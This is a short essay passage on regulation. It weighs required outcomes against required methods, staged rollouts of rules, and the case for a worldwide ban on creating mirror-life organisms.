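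Regulators can reduce the danger by requiring a result and leaving the method open. If every hospital must be able to work for a week without the internet, one might keep paper records and another might run its own servers. But inspectors still have to check compliance, and hospitals will tend to prepare for whatever the inspectors test. If the test always simulates the same kind of outage, all the hospitals may be ready for that kind but unprepared for another. Changing the tests without notice would help, but it would make compliance more expensive and less predictable.

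Introducing a rule in a few regions first, say five years before the others, also helps because any flaw has time to show before the rule applies everywhere. But people in the other regions go without its protection in the meantime, which is hard to defend if the rule turns out to be good. Introducing a rule in stages is also useless when a single breach anywhere could harm everyone.

Mirror life is that kind of danger, so a ban would have to cover every country from the start. A ban creates less of a common weakness than a required method does, because laboratories that avoid the same experiment do not come to depend on the same equipment. Its main drawback is the research it prevents. If Ellington is right that mirror bacteria would compete poorly, a ban that also covered work on useful molecules could delay medicines for decades, while a ban limited to creating the organisms would prevent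 very little useful research.
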